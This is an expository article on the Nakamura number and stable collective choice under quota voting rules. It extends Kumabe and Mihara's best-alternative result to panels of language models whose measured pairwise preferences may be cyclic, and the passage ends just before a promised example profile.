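# Does the Nakamura number bound stable collective choice when the voters are language models with cyclic preferences?

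## Voting rules, stable outcomes and language models as voters

Every voting rule has a Nakamura number, a quantity from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The larger the number, the more alternatives a group can consider and still be certain that at least one is stable, meaning that no set of voters with the power to replace it would agree on a replacement. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved the underlying theorem in 1979. The theorem assumes that no voter has cyclic preferences, so it does not cover a voter who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

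Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer in this circular way when researchers ask them to choose between options two at a time. If several such models vote together, it is unclear whether Nakamura's guarantee still holds, fully or in part.

In the example used throughout, five language models, numbered 1 to 5, vote on a clause for a constitution, here meaning a document of written principles for how an AI system should behave. The clause covers doubtful requests from users. Under clause a the system refuses, under clause b it asks what the request is for, and under clause c it helps but adds a warning. Sometimes there is a fourth candidate, d, under which the system passes the request to a human. One clause replaces another only if at least four of the five models agree.

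### Simple games, dominance and the core

A simple game describes a voting rule by listing the groups of voters that can impose a decision, called winning coalitions. Kumabe and Mihara (2010), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, require only that the list contain at least one group and exclude the empty group. The six winning coalitions in the example are the five possible groups of four models and the full group of five. A simple game is a quota rule when any q of the n voters form a winning coalition, so the example is the quota rule with n = 5 and q = 4.

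The agenda is the set of alternatives before the voters, and m is the number of alternatives. With clauses a, b and c, m is three, and adding d makes it four. Each voter has a strict preference, a relation in which preferring x to y rules out preferring y to x. A voter may prefer neither alternative in a pair. A profile lists every voter's preference.

Alternative x dominates alternative y if every member of some winning coalition strictly prefers x to y. The core is the set of alternatives on the agenda that no other alternative dominates. From here on, "stable" means "in the core".

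Suppose models 1 and 2 rank the clauses a, b, c from most to least preferred, model 3 ranks them b, a, c, model 4 ranks them a, c, b, and model 5 ranks them c, b, a. Models 1 to 4 all prefer a to c, so a dominates c. Only three models prefer a to b, and only three prefer b to c, so both majorities fall short of the quota. The core is therefore {a, b}, and either clause stays if it is the standing clause. Under simple majority, with q = 3, a would also dominate b, and the core would shrink to {a}.

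The core can also be empty. Suppose models 1 and 2 rank the clauses c, a, b, model 3 ranks them a, b, c, and models 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a. Under simple majority, a dominates b (models 1, 2 and 3), b dominates c (models 3, 4 and 5), and c dominates a (models 1, 2, 4 and 5). For every clause, a majority prefers some other clause. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority preference is cyclic even though each individual ranking is transitive. Under the four-of-five rule, b and c both stay in the core, because the only preference shared by four models is for c over a.

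### Cycles, intransitivity and best alternatives

A preference is acyclic if it contains no circle of strict preferences of any length. It is intransitive if, for some x, y and z, it ranks x over y and y over z but not x over z. The difference matters for this subject, although people often use "intransitive" and "cyclic" interchangeably.

A model that prefers a to b and b to c but has no strict preference between a and c has intransitive preferences, because transitivity requires it to prefer a to c. Its preferences are not cyclic, because it does not prefer c to a, so Nakamura's theorem still covers it. A model that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has preferences that are both intransitive and cyclic, and the theorem does not cover it. Intransitivity and cyclicity coincide only when the model has a strict preference between every pair of options, since any failure of transitivity then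 produces a cycle of three. If some pairs can be undecided, evidence of intransitivity alone does not show that a voter violates Nakamura's assumption of acyclic preferences.

A best alternative (technically, a "maximal element") is one to which the voter strictly prefers no other alternative on the agenda. The merely intransitive model has one, clause a. The cyclic model has none on the agenda {a, b, c}, since for each clause there is another it prefers. A model with no strict preferences has three. Best alternatives also depend on the agenda. If the cyclic model prefers d to each of the other clauses, then d is its best alternative on {a, b, c, d}, even though its preferences among a, b and c are still cyclic. A best alternative on one agenda therefore doesn't guarantee that a preference is acyclic. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) notes that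 a preference is acyclic precisely when it has a best alternative on every finite set of alternatives.

A stable alternative need not be any voter's first choice. Kumabe and Mihara (2010) give an example with three voters under majority rule whose preferences over a, b and c form a Condorcet cycle. Voter 1 would also replace a fourth alternative, d, with a, voter 2 would replace it with b, and voter 3 with c. No two voters agree on a replacement, so d is the only member of the core, even though every voter prefers something else to it. Being in the core is therefore a weak recommendation for a clause, since it means only that no majority agrees on a replacement.

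### The Nakamura number and the theorem

The Nakamura number, ν, of a simple game is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no voter common to all of them. If some voter belongs to every winning coalition, and so has a veto, no such collection of coalitions exists and ν is infinite.

For quota rules there is a short formula, which Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, credit to work by Ferejohn and Grether in 1974 and Peleg in 1978. One can get it by counting the voters whom coalitions leave out. A winning coalition has at least q members, so it omits at most n − q voters. Then k winning coalitions together omit at most k(n − q) voters. For no voter to be common to all k, each of the n voters must be missing from at least one coalition, which requires

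k(n − q) ≥ n, or k ≥ n/(n − q).

So ν cannot be less than n/(n − q) rounded up. It is also no more than that. Split the voters into that many groups, none larger than n − q, and for each group form the coalition of everybody outside it. Every such coalition has at least q members and so wins, and each voter is missing from one of them. Hence

ν = n/(n − q), rounded up,

with n/0 counting as infinite.

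| Rule | n | q | n/(n − q) | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of four | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Majority of five | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Four of five | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unanimity of five | 5 | 5 | 5/0 | infinite |

For the majority of five, Freixas and Kurz give three winning coalitions with no voter common to all three, although any two share one: {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The same coalitions make the core empty in the Condorcet example above. Under the four-of-five rule, it takes all five groups of four, each omitting a different model, to leave no voter in common.

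Simple majority with four voters is a special case because it requires three votes out of four, which is a demanding majority. With five or more voters, ν for simple majority is always 3. Adding models to a panel therefore doesn't raise ν unless the quota also rises as a share of the panel. A quota of 80 votes out of 100 gives ν = 5, the same as four out of five. No rule for five models can have a higher ν than four out of five without giving one of them a veto, because Freixas and Kurz show that ν never exceeds the number of voters, n, when there is no veto.

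Some designers might want to give a stronger model more votes than a weaker one. The formula, with total voting weight in place of n, then gives only a lower bound on ν. Freixas and Kurz give an example with sixteen voters, a total weight of 100 and a quota of 90, where the formula yields 10 but ν is 11. Underestimating ν is harmless because the actual guarantee is slightly better than the formula implies.

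By Nakamura's theorem, the core is non-empty for every profile of acyclic preferences exactly when the number of alternatives, m, is finite and smaller than ν. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, add that the same result holds if voters must have full rankings, so this stricter requirement does not raise the limit on m.

In the example ν is 5, so with three or four clauses at least one is stable whatever acyclic preferences the five models have. With a fifth clause, e, the core can be empty. Suppose model 1 ranks the clauses a, b, c, d, e, model 2 ranks them b, c, d, e, a, and each later model starts one letter further along. Every model except model 2 then prefers a to b, every model except model 3 prefers b to c, and so on, until every model except model 1 prefers e to a. Each clause loses to another by four votes to one, so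 the core is empty. Many other profiles over five clauses do have a stable clause. The theorem establishes when a stable clause is guaranteed without knowing the preferences, but it does not show how often the core would be empty in practice.

The condition that m be finite matters, although Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, remark that Nakamura himself disregarded it as a necessary condition. If the agenda were every clause anyone could ever write, and all five models always preferred the longer of two clauses, nothing would be stable even under unanimity, although no model's preferences would be cyclic. A fixed shortlist of clauses avoids this problem.

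The theorem also gives the quota needed for a given agenda, because m is below ν exactly when q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. Five models need four votes when there are three clauses, and unanimity when there are five. A hundred voters with ten clauses need 91 votes. High quotas have a drawback. In their 2008 paper, Kumabe and Mihara prove that a finite rule without a veto can have ν above 3 only if some splits of the voters leave neither side winning. The three-to-two splits in the example are of this kind. The four-of-five rule secures a stable clause partly by leaving the choice between a and b undecided, which gives the advantage to whichever clause was there first.

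### How a language model becomes a voter

All of this assumes voters with strict preferences, which researchers have to construct from a language model's answers. "Preference" here means a pattern of choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define it as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so that they can leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, are more cautious and mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering had generated its choices, whatever happens inside it. Nakamura's theorem requires nothing more, because it treats each voter simply as a relation on a set.

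Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, questions that make it pick one of two options and don't allow "neither" as an answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply with only the letter. A model's output is partly random, so a single reply is weak evidence. Mazeika and colleagues therefore put most prompts to each model ten times, at the ordinary randomness setting, and recorded how often each option won.

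The order of the options is a more serious problem. Many models show position bias, a tendency to pick the option listed first, or the one listed second, regardless of its content. If a model that always picks the first option is asked to choose between a and b, then b and c, then c and a, with the options listed in that order, its answers form a perfect cycle whatever the clauses contain. Researchers can correct for this by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers, so that this model splits fifty-fifty on every pair.

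Mazeika and colleagues interpret such a fifty-fifty result as indifference. In their view, some models always pick A when they have no preference and the question does not let them say so. They found that pooling both orders markedly improved predictions of choices held out from the fitting. This supports treating these pairs as undecided, though pooling would also give a fifty-fifty result for a model that had a preference but let position override it. Order can also affect more than a few close calls. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, a task similar to choosing between constitutional clauses. The violations covered seven principles. They compared 30 sets of questions in both orders, and in 26 of them, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the principles or the places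 where no ranking was possible. In one set for the model Grok, a principle fell from the worst violation to the second-mildest.

Chawla and colleagues give perhaps the most complete procedure. For every pair among 50 items, they wrote four versions of the question, using two phrasings of the comparison, each with and without a role for the model to play. They asked each version several times in both orders, labeling the options with randomly drawn letters in case a model tends to pick "A". They discarded replies that named neither option, counted the wins for each item, and divided by the number of usable replies. For models that reason at length before answering, they took the answer at the end of the reasoning. Wasson and colleagues instead read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first output token (a token is a word or piece of a word). This removes the need for repeated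 sampling, but it measures the answer before the model has done any reasoning.

Wang and colleagues went beyond asking models which task they preferred and made them carry out the one they chose, because what people say they want is known to differ from what they choose when their choices have consequences. In a vote on clauses, the model's answer is its ballot, so the forced choice measures the input to the voting rule, even if it is a poor guide to how the model would behave under the clause it voted for.

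Each of these procedures produces a frequency for each pair, but the theorem needs a strict preference. A cut-off can convert one into the other. If the model picks x over y in more than a certain share of its answers, x counts as strictly preferred to y; if neither alternative passes the cut-off, the pair is left undecided. The choice of cut-off can decide whether the voter is cyclic. Suppose a model gives 20 answers on each pair, ten in each order, and picks a over b 14 times, b over c 13 times and c over a 11 times. With a cut-off of one half, its preference is a cycle and it has no best alternative. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, the narrow preference for c over a no longer counts, which leaves the intransitive but acyclic preference described earlier, with a as the best alternative. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, the model has no strict preferences and all three clauses are best.

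Raising the cut-off can only delete strict preferences, so it can break cycles but never create them, and it can enlarge the core but never shrink it. A high cut-off therefore makes stable outcomes easier to get, but it leaves voters who object to almost nothing. Wasson and colleagues tested their models at one half and at nine tenths, requiring every pair to fit a single ranking at that level. The choices of one model, DeepSeek, passed in 9 of 12 sets at one half and in none at nine tenths. The number fell because DeepSeek's leanings were mostly too weak to count at the higher level, not because they became more cyclic. A voting rule that ignored weak leanings would treat DeepSeek as a voter with few firm opinions about which principle matters more.

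## Why the Nakamura bound needs a best alternative, not acyclic preferences

Whether a model counts as cyclic can depend only on the choice of cut-off, so it matters how much Nakamura's theorem relies on acyclic preferences. Only one line of the proof uses them. Kumabe and Mihara (2010) showed that the bound stays the same if acyclicity is replaced by the weaker assumption that each voter has a best alternative on the agenda. The voter's preferences among the other alternatives may be cyclic.

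### Why a short agenda always has a stable alternative

Take a voting rule with Nakamura number ν, voters with acyclic preferences, and a finite agenda of m < ν alternatives. Suppose, for contradiction, that the core is empty.

1. For every alternative x, some other alternative y dominates x. Choose one such y for each x, and a winning coalition S(x) whose members all strictly prefer that y to x.
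2. This gives at most m winning coalitions, which is fewer than ν. By the definition of ν, some voter belongs to all of them.
3. For every alternative on the agenda, that voter strictly prefers something else.
4. Start at any alternative, move to the one this voter prefers to it, then to the one it prefers to that, and so on. The agenda is finite, so the walk must come back to an alternative it has already passed. The steps between the two visits form a circle of strict preferences.
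5. The voter's preferences are acyclic, so there is no such circle, and the core cannot be empty.

Acyclicity enters only at step 5. Step 4 relies on the agenda being finite, because on an infinite one the walk might never return.

Suppose that under the four-of-five rule, b dominates a, c dominates b, d dominates c, and a dominates d. The coalition behind each dominance leaves out at most one model. Together the four coalitions leave out at most four, so at least one of the five models belongs to all of them. That model prefers b to a, c to b, d to c, and a to d, so its preferences are cyclic.

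Ishikawa and Nakamura take the steps in a different order, first following dominance around the agenda until it forms a cycle, then observing that no voter with acyclic preferences can belong to every coalition behind it. Their version shows that when all voters have acyclic preferences, any dominance cycle contains at least ν alternatives. Five models with acyclic preferences voting by the four-of-five rule can therefore never produce a collective cycle of three or four clauses, even on an agenda of twenty.

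### Building the paradox when the agenda is too long

The other half of the theorem is that when m is at least ν, some profile of acyclic preferences leaves the core empty. Kumabe and Mihara (2007) prove this by constructing such a profile.

By the definition of ν, there are ν winning coalitions such that no voter belongs to all of them. We arrange ν alternatives in a circle, each preferred to the next, and assign a different link of the circle to each coalition. Every voter is missing from at least one coalition, so we give each voter all the links except the one assigned to the first coalition they are missing from. The remaining links form a chain, so every voter's preferences are acyclic. The members of each coalition all keep its assigned link, because voters only lose the link of a coalition they don't belong to. Each link therefore has the support of a winning coalition, and every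 alternative in the circle loses to another. If the agenda has further alternatives, every voter ranks them below those in the circle.

Applied to the majority of five, this procedure produces the Condorcet example from earlier. It assigns the link a over b to the coalition {1, 2, 3}, b over c to {3, 4, 5}, and c over a to {1, 2, 4, 5}. Models 4 and 5 are missing from the first coalition, so they lose a over b and rank the clauses b, c, a. Models 1 and 2 are missing from the second, so they lose b over c and rank them c, a, b. Model 3 is missing only from the third, so it loses c over a and ranks them a, b, c.

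Requiring complete rankings does not raise the limit on m, because every voter in this construction can have a complete ranking with a single favourite.

### Replacing acyclicity with a best alternative

Most responses to an empty core have changed what counts as a good collective outcome while still requiring individual preferences to be at least acyclic. Kumabe and Mihara instead relax the condition on individuals, requiring only that each voter have a best alternative on the agenda. They prove that the core is non-empty for every such profile if and only if m is smaller than ν.

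Steps 1 to 3 of the proof stay the same and produce a voter who, for every alternative on the agenda, strictly prefers another. This voter has no best alternative, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is shorter than Nakamura's because it skips the walk around the agenda, and it doesn't require the agenda to be finite. The earlier proof of the converse still works, because the voters in the paradox above have complete rankings and therefore have best alternatives.

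On a finite agenda, every acyclic preference has a best alternative, so the new theorem covers all the voters that Nakamura's did and some others. On an infinite agenda, neither assumption implies the other. This matters little for panels of models without a veto, because ν is then at most the number of voters, and an infinite agenda always exceeds it. With a veto, the new theorem can guarantee a stable alternative even on an infinite agenda. For example, if all five models must agree to a change and each has a favourite among infinitely many clauses, each favourite is stable because the model that favours it will not vote to replace it.

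Cycles below a voter's best alternative do not make the core any less stable. Suppose a model prefers d to everything else, but also prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. It may join coalitions to replace a with c, b with a, and c with b, but it never joins one to replace d. The core can be empty only if some voter helps to vote out every alternative, so this model cannot be that voter. A model that ranks the clauses d, a, b, c may also join coalitions to replace a, b and c, but never d, so the cyclic model threatens stability no more than this one does.

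### Fifteen objections against sixteen

For quota rules, counting gives the same result. Say that a model objects to a clause if it strictly prefers another clause on the agenda. Under the four-of-five rule with four clauses, the core is empty only if at least four models object to each clause, for a total of at least 16 objections. A model with a best clause doesn't object to that clause, so it objects to at most three, and five such models make at most 15 objections. At least one clause therefore faces no more than three objections and is stable.

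The count takes no account of how a model orders the clauses it objects to. In the following profile, every model has cyclic preferences:

| Model | Best clause | Cycle among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b over c, c over d, d over b |
| 2 | b | a over c, c over d, d over a |
| 3 | c | a over b, b over d, d over a |
| 4 | d | a over b, b over c, c over a |
| 5 | a | b over c, c over d, d over b |

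Clause a dominates b because every model except model 2 prefers a to b. Clause b dominates c with every vote except model 3's, and c dominates d with every vote except model 4's. The core would be empty only if some clause also dominated a. Clause d comes closest, but only models 2, 3 and 4 prefer it to a, one vote short of the quota, so the core contains only a. The models have made all 15 objections available to them, and only a model with no best clause could have made a sixteenth.

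In general, an empty core under a quota rule requires at least mq objections, and n voters with best alternatives can supply at most n(m − 1). The core is therefore certain to be non-empty when

mq > n(m − 1),

which is the same condition on the quota as before, now without acyclicity. With five clauses and the four-of-five rule, an empty core takes 20 objections and the models can supply exactly 20. The earlier profile of five rotated rankings uses every one of them.

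### Which rules gain from the weaker assumption

On an agenda of three, a model has a best alternative exactly when its preferences are acyclic. Suppose a model has no best clause among a, b and c, and prefers b to a. It must also prefer something to b. That cannot be a, since a strict preference runs only one way, so it is c. By the same reasoning, the clause it prefers to c must be a. The model therefore prefers b to a, c to b and a to c, which is a cycle. Conversely, a cycle through all three clauses leaves none of them best. With only two alternatives, a strict preference always has a best one and never a cycle. An agenda needs at least four alternatives for a model to have both a best alternative and a cycle.

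A rule guarantees a stable outcome on four alternatives only if its ν is at least 5. Simple majority with three or more voters has a ν of 3 or 4, so Kumabe and Mihara's theorem doesn't help. To reach 5, a quota rule must require more than three quarters of the votes, such as 6 out of 7 or 76 out of 100. A rule without a veto also needs at least five voters, by Freixas and Kurz's limit on ν. Four out of five is therefore the smallest quota rule without a veto for which the weaker assumption makes a difference.

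Even there, the theorem covers only a minority of the possible cyclic patterns. A model with a strict preference on all six pairs of four clauses can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of preference, of which 24 are rankings and 40 contain a cycle. Only 8 of those 40 have a best clause, since there are four choices for the best clause and two directions in which the other three can form a cycle. The theorem therefore covers one in five cyclic patterns, though language models need not produce the patterns equally often.

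An experimenter who wants to know whether the guarantee applies should therefore look for best alternatives as well as cycles. A simple measure of cyclicity is the share of triples on which a model's choices form a cycle. Suppose two models each have a cycle among a, b and c, but the first prefers d to all three and the second prefers all three to d. Each model has one cyclic triple out of four, so the measure is 25 per cent for both. Only the first model satisfies Kumabe and Mihara's assumption, because d is its best alternative.

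### The core without majority dissatisfaction

The count of 15 against 16 proves more than stability requires. One clause dominates another only if four models agree on the replacement, but the count included every objection, whichever replacement the model preferred. Kumabe and Mihara define a stricter notion of stability that counts objections this way. A voter is dissatisfied with x if it strictly prefers some alternative on the agenda to x. The core without majority dissatisfaction is the set of alternatives for which no winning coalition consists entirely of dissatisfied voters. "Majority" here means any winning coalition, so under the four-of-five rule it takes four dissatisfied models to reject a clause.

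Every alternative that passes this test is in the ordinary core, but not every member of the core passes it. Kumabe and Mihara give an example with three voters, five alternatives and majority rule:

| Voter | Strict preferences | Best alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over d, e over b, e over c | a and e |
| 2 | b over d, e over a, e over c | b and e |
| 3 | c over d, e over a, e over b | c and e |

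Two voters prefer e to a, two prefer e to b, and two prefer e to c, so the core excludes a, b and c and is {d, e}. Alternative d is in the core only because each voter would replace it with a different alternative. All three voters are dissatisfied with d, so the core without majority dissatisfaction is {e}.

Their second example is the earlier Condorcet cycle over a, b and c, with d as the only stable alternative. The core without majority dissatisfaction is empty there, because all three voters are dissatisfied with d and two are dissatisfied with each of a, b and c. A profile can therefore have a stable alternative but none that also avoids majority dissatisfaction. Kumabe and Mihara prove that this cannot happen when m is smaller than ν and every voter has a best alternative, because both cores are then non-empty. Their example falls outside this result because it has four alternatives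 and a ν of 3.

The stricter core depends only on which alternatives each voter considers best, so cycles among the others don't affect it. Under a quota rule, an alternative is in the stricter core exactly when at least n − q + 1 voters have it among their best. When four of five models must agree, that threshold is two. This gives perhaps the simplest proof of the guarantee in the running example. If five models each have a best clause and there are four clauses, at least two models must share one, and that clause is in the stricter core.

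The stricter core also avoids an objection to the ordinary core, whose only member can be a clause that no model puts first. Every alternative in the stricter core is a best alternative for at least one model in each winning coalition.

Kumabe and Mihara describe a procedure for finding it. The person running the vote announces the agenda and then proposes each alternative in turn. Each voter says whether it is dissatisfied, meaning that it prefers something else on the agenda, but doesn't have to name what it prefers. If the dissatisfied voters include a winning coalition, the alternative is eliminated. With ten clauses, each model answers ten questions, compared with 45 if it had to compare every pair. The procedure relies on sincere answers. With language models it would also need checks like those researchers already make for position bias, because a model that tends to answer "yes" to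 any question about dissatisfaction would look like a voter with no best clause, regardless of its pairwise choices.

Kumabe and Mihara concede that the idea of letting a coalition reject an alternative without agreeing on a replacement may lack strong support, especially if each alternative completely describes how things will be for everybody. In its defence, they point out that the ordinary core may contain too many alternatives, in which case even weak grounds for removing some could be welcome, and their theorem ensures that at least one remains. They add that the ordinary core also has a weakness, since a coalition can reject an alternative in favour of one that will itself be rejected later.

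The example Kumabe and Mihara find most persuasive is a contest to pick the best economics articles of 2010. If two of three experts each prefer some other article to article x, it seems reasonable to drop x even if they prefer different ones. Each expert can imagine getting their own choice, as they could with private goods in plentiful supply. Kumabe and Mihara accept that the argument is somewhat weaker for a public good, because everyone has to share the same one.

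A clause in a constitution is much closer to a public good, because the same clause will govern the system regardless of which models voted for it. If four models want to remove clause d, but two would replace it with a, one with b and one with c, their shared dissatisfaction does not settle which clause the system should follow. The ordinary core therefore seems the better test for deciding whether to change a clause already in force. The case for the stricter core is stronger when a panel is choosing from a new shortlist and no clause is already in force.

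### Announcing the agenda before asking for preferences

Unlike acyclicity, having a best alternative depends on the agenda as well as the preference. Kumabe and Mihara therefore change the usual order of events in social choice theory, which they trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow's account, voters first report their preferences over all possible alternatives, and the planner can then apply a rule to whatever agenda arises. Under the weaker assumption that voters have a best alternative, this order would give the planner only a partial rule, because a voter might have a best alternative on some agendas and none on others. Kumabe and Mihara instead have the planner announce the agenda first, and the voters then work out and report their preferences on it. They suggest that this may be closer to how groups decide.

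They claim one advantage of this order is that a voter does not need a single preference that holds across situations. It may use different considerations for different agendas, as long as it has a best alternative on the current one.

Language models seem to need this latitude. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models. They asked the same questions either on their own or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from life expectancy to "better vibes". For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of settings, and 37 per cent of the 300 tests showed a statistically significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant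 differences in 33 of its 60 tests, compared with 15 of 60 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. In a second experiment, with 50 possible outcomes, the broad order of the categories held across settings, but the rankings within categories changed substantially. Changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt or changing the randomness setting.

It would therefore be risky to record a model's preferences once and reuse them as its ballot in every later vote. But Trhlik and colleagues varied the task, whereas Kumabe and Mihara's scenario concerns the list of alternatives. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested changes to the list by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between job candidates, sometimes with a decoy added, a third candidate clearly worse than one of the other two but not the other. The decoy made the models more likely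 to choose the candidate who was clearly better than it. The effect varied with the model and the job, and GPT-4 showed none in an initial test for a mechanical engineer job. Both models are several generations old, so the result shows that this kind of dependence can occur but is weak evidence of its size in current models.

According to *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), there is ample evidence that the order and surface form of options affect language models. Dedicated decision models return a probability for each option on a list. The paper found no earlier direct measurement of whether the odds between two options stay fixed in these models when the other options change.

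If the list does affect a model's choices, the usual method of showing it only two clauses at a time may produce a cycle even if the model would have a clear best clause when shown all four together. This is because each of the six pairs is a different agenda, and the cycle comes from combining answers across them. Including the full shortlist in every question, even when the model has to compare only two clauses, would come closer to the scenario the theorem describes.

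The best alternative in the theorem has to be best according to the same choices that decide whether one clause replaces another. If the panel showed each model the whole list and asked for its favourite, every model that answered would name a best clause, and the panel could compute the stricter core from the answers, but those favourites might not meet this requirement. A model might name d as its favourite from the full list and still choose a when asked to compare a with d. If the panel's rules allow anyone to challenge the winning clause with a rival, the model's vote in that comparison counts, so d was not its best alternative.

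## What remains of the bound when some voters have no best alternative

For every clause on the agenda, a model with no best clause prefers some other clause, so it can join every coalition that favors a change. Kumabe and Mihara's theorem excludes exactly these voters, who on an agenda of three clauses include every model with cyclic preferences. The results below show how much of the guarantee survives when some or all of the voters have no best clause. They are derived here from the definitions, not taken from a paper, and the proofs are given in full.

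In the thirteenth century, the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull designed a method for electing abbesses, abbots and bishops that allowed voters to have cyclic preferences, such as c over d, d over e and e over c. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, defend allowing such voters with the example of Bob, who is often in a hurry. Bob prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each is worth a slightly longer wait. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant, because the extra wait is then too long. Llull's method gives a candidate one point for every head-to-head contest it wins or ties, and the most points win, so there is always at least one winner. Stability is a stronger requirement, that no winning coalition wants to replace the outcome.

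### When every voter may be cyclic

Suppose all five models prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Every member of any winning coalition would then replace a with c, b with a, and c with b, so the core is empty under the four-of-five rule. It is also empty under unanimity and under dictatorship, where a change passes if and only if one particular voter wants it. With more than three alternatives, the shared cycle can run through all of them, or through three with the rest ranked below. No rule can therefore guarantee a stable outcome on three or more alternatives if voters may have any strict preferences, including cyclic ones.

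A strict preference between two alternatives cannot form a cycle. With only two alternatives, a and b, the core is empty only if one winning coalition prefers a to b and another prefers b to a. No voter can belong to both, so ν must be 2. Freixas and Kurz begin with this case, a committee in which a group and its opponents can each change the status quo, so the decision may flip back and forth forever. If ν is at least 3, any two winning coalitions share a voter, so the core is non-empty. With arbitrary strict preferences, the core is certain to be non-empty exactly when m is below the smaller of ν and 3.

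| Rule | ν | Largest safe agenda if every voter has a best alternative | Largest safe agenda with any strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of five | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of five | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Four of five | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 91 of 100 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Unanimity of five | infinite | no limit | 2 |
| Dictatorship | infinite | no limit | 2 |

Simple majority with five voters is unaffected, because it only ever guaranteed a stable choice between two alternatives. Only supermajority rules lose part of their guarantee, and people often choose these rules for their stability. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, imagine a designer who must fix the voting rule before knowing anyone's preferences and wants a stable policy to exist however much the voters disagree. If each proposal simply faces the status quo, this designer needs a two-thirds majority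 for three alternatives and something close to unanimity for a long list. According to Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, the Venetian procedure for electing the doge, developed in 1268, required a supermajority that matches a modern formula for preventing cycles. The formula holds only under certain conditions on voters' preferences and their distribution across society.

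A high quota can prevent a collective cycle when voters disagree in a circle, as in Condorcet's paradox, because it stops each majority from getting its way. It doesn't help when all the voters share one cycle, because they agree on every comparison. Pongou and Tondji also study a procedure in which sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote, and find that a simple majority is then enough for a stable choice among three alternatives. But they assume fully rational voters, so their result doesn't establish stability for voters with cyclic preferences.

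Heitzig describes a closely related collapse in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, observing that a group can reject an alternative on the ground that everybody prefers another only if at least one member has minimally rational preferences. Heitzig therefore weakens the ground for rejection, so that a unanimous preference for c over a rules out a only if no chain of unanimous preferences leads from a back to c. The shared cycle contains such a chain, since everybody prefers a to b and b to c, so all three clauses remain acceptable. The panel then has something to choose, but its choice is not stable in the sense used here, because if it adopts a, all five models will still vote to replace it with c.

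### When only some voters lack a best alternative

A panel in which every model has the same cycle is an extreme case. Suppose instead that k of the n voters have no best alternative on the agenda and the other n − k have one. Under a quota rule with m of 3 or more, the core is certain to be non-empty exactly when

m(n − q) < n − k,

which for any quota short of unanimity is the same as m < (n − k)/(n − q).

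To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose the core is empty.

1. For every alternative x there is a coalition of at least q voters who agree on a replacement for x.
2. Each of these m coalitions leaves out at most n − q voters, so together they leave out at most m(n − q).
3. A voter with a best alternative never joins the coalition against it. Each of the n − k voters who have one is therefore missing from at least one coalition. The other k can belong to all of them.
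4. So m(n − q) is at least n − k, and the condition fails.

For the converse, suppose m(n − q) is at least n − k and arrange the alternatives in a circle of preferences, as in the earlier construction of the paradox. Give the k voters this whole circle as their preference. Divide the others into m groups of at most n − q voters, one for each link. Each group drops its own link, which leaves its voters with a complete ranking. Each link then lacks at most n − q votes, so it has at least q, and every alternative loses to the one before it in the circle. The construction requires m to be at least 3 because the k voters must have a cycle.

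| Voters with no best alternative (k) | Four of five: (n − k)/(n − q) | Largest safe agenda | Seven of nine: (n − k)/(n − q) | Largest safe agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The largest safe agenda never falls below two under these rules, because ν is at least 3 and every voter has a best alternative when there are only two. Seven of nine and four of five both have a ν of 5, but only seven of nine still protects three alternatives when two voters are cyclic. The Nakamura number alone therefore doesn't show how well a rule will withstand cyclic voters, because rounding n/(n − q) up to a whole number hides the difference between the two rules.

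In the worst case, the k voters with no best alternative support every replacement that anyone proposes. The remaining n − k voters then need only q − k votes among themselves, and the usual formula for ν gives (n − k)/(n − q) for that smaller panel, before rounding. For example, two cyclic models can reduce a four-of-five rule to majority rule among the other three voters, and three is the smallest panel in which Condorcet's paradox occurs.

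Under this condition, a rule can have up to n − m(n − q) − 1 cyclic voters and still guarantee a stable choice, provided this number is not negative. With a hundred voters and three clauses, a quota of 67 allows no cyclic voters, a quota of 68 allows three, and a quota of 80 allows 39. Each vote added to the quota allows m more cyclic voters, so a designer who expects a few of them should avoid the lowest quota that the original theorem permits. Raising the quota also increases the advantage of whichever clause is already in force, which is why Pongou and Tondji's designer wants the smallest majority that secures stability.

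### Two cyclic models out of five

Under the four-of-five rule, two cyclic models are enough to empty the core on three clauses. In this profile, models 1 and 2 share a cycle and the other three have ordinary rankings:
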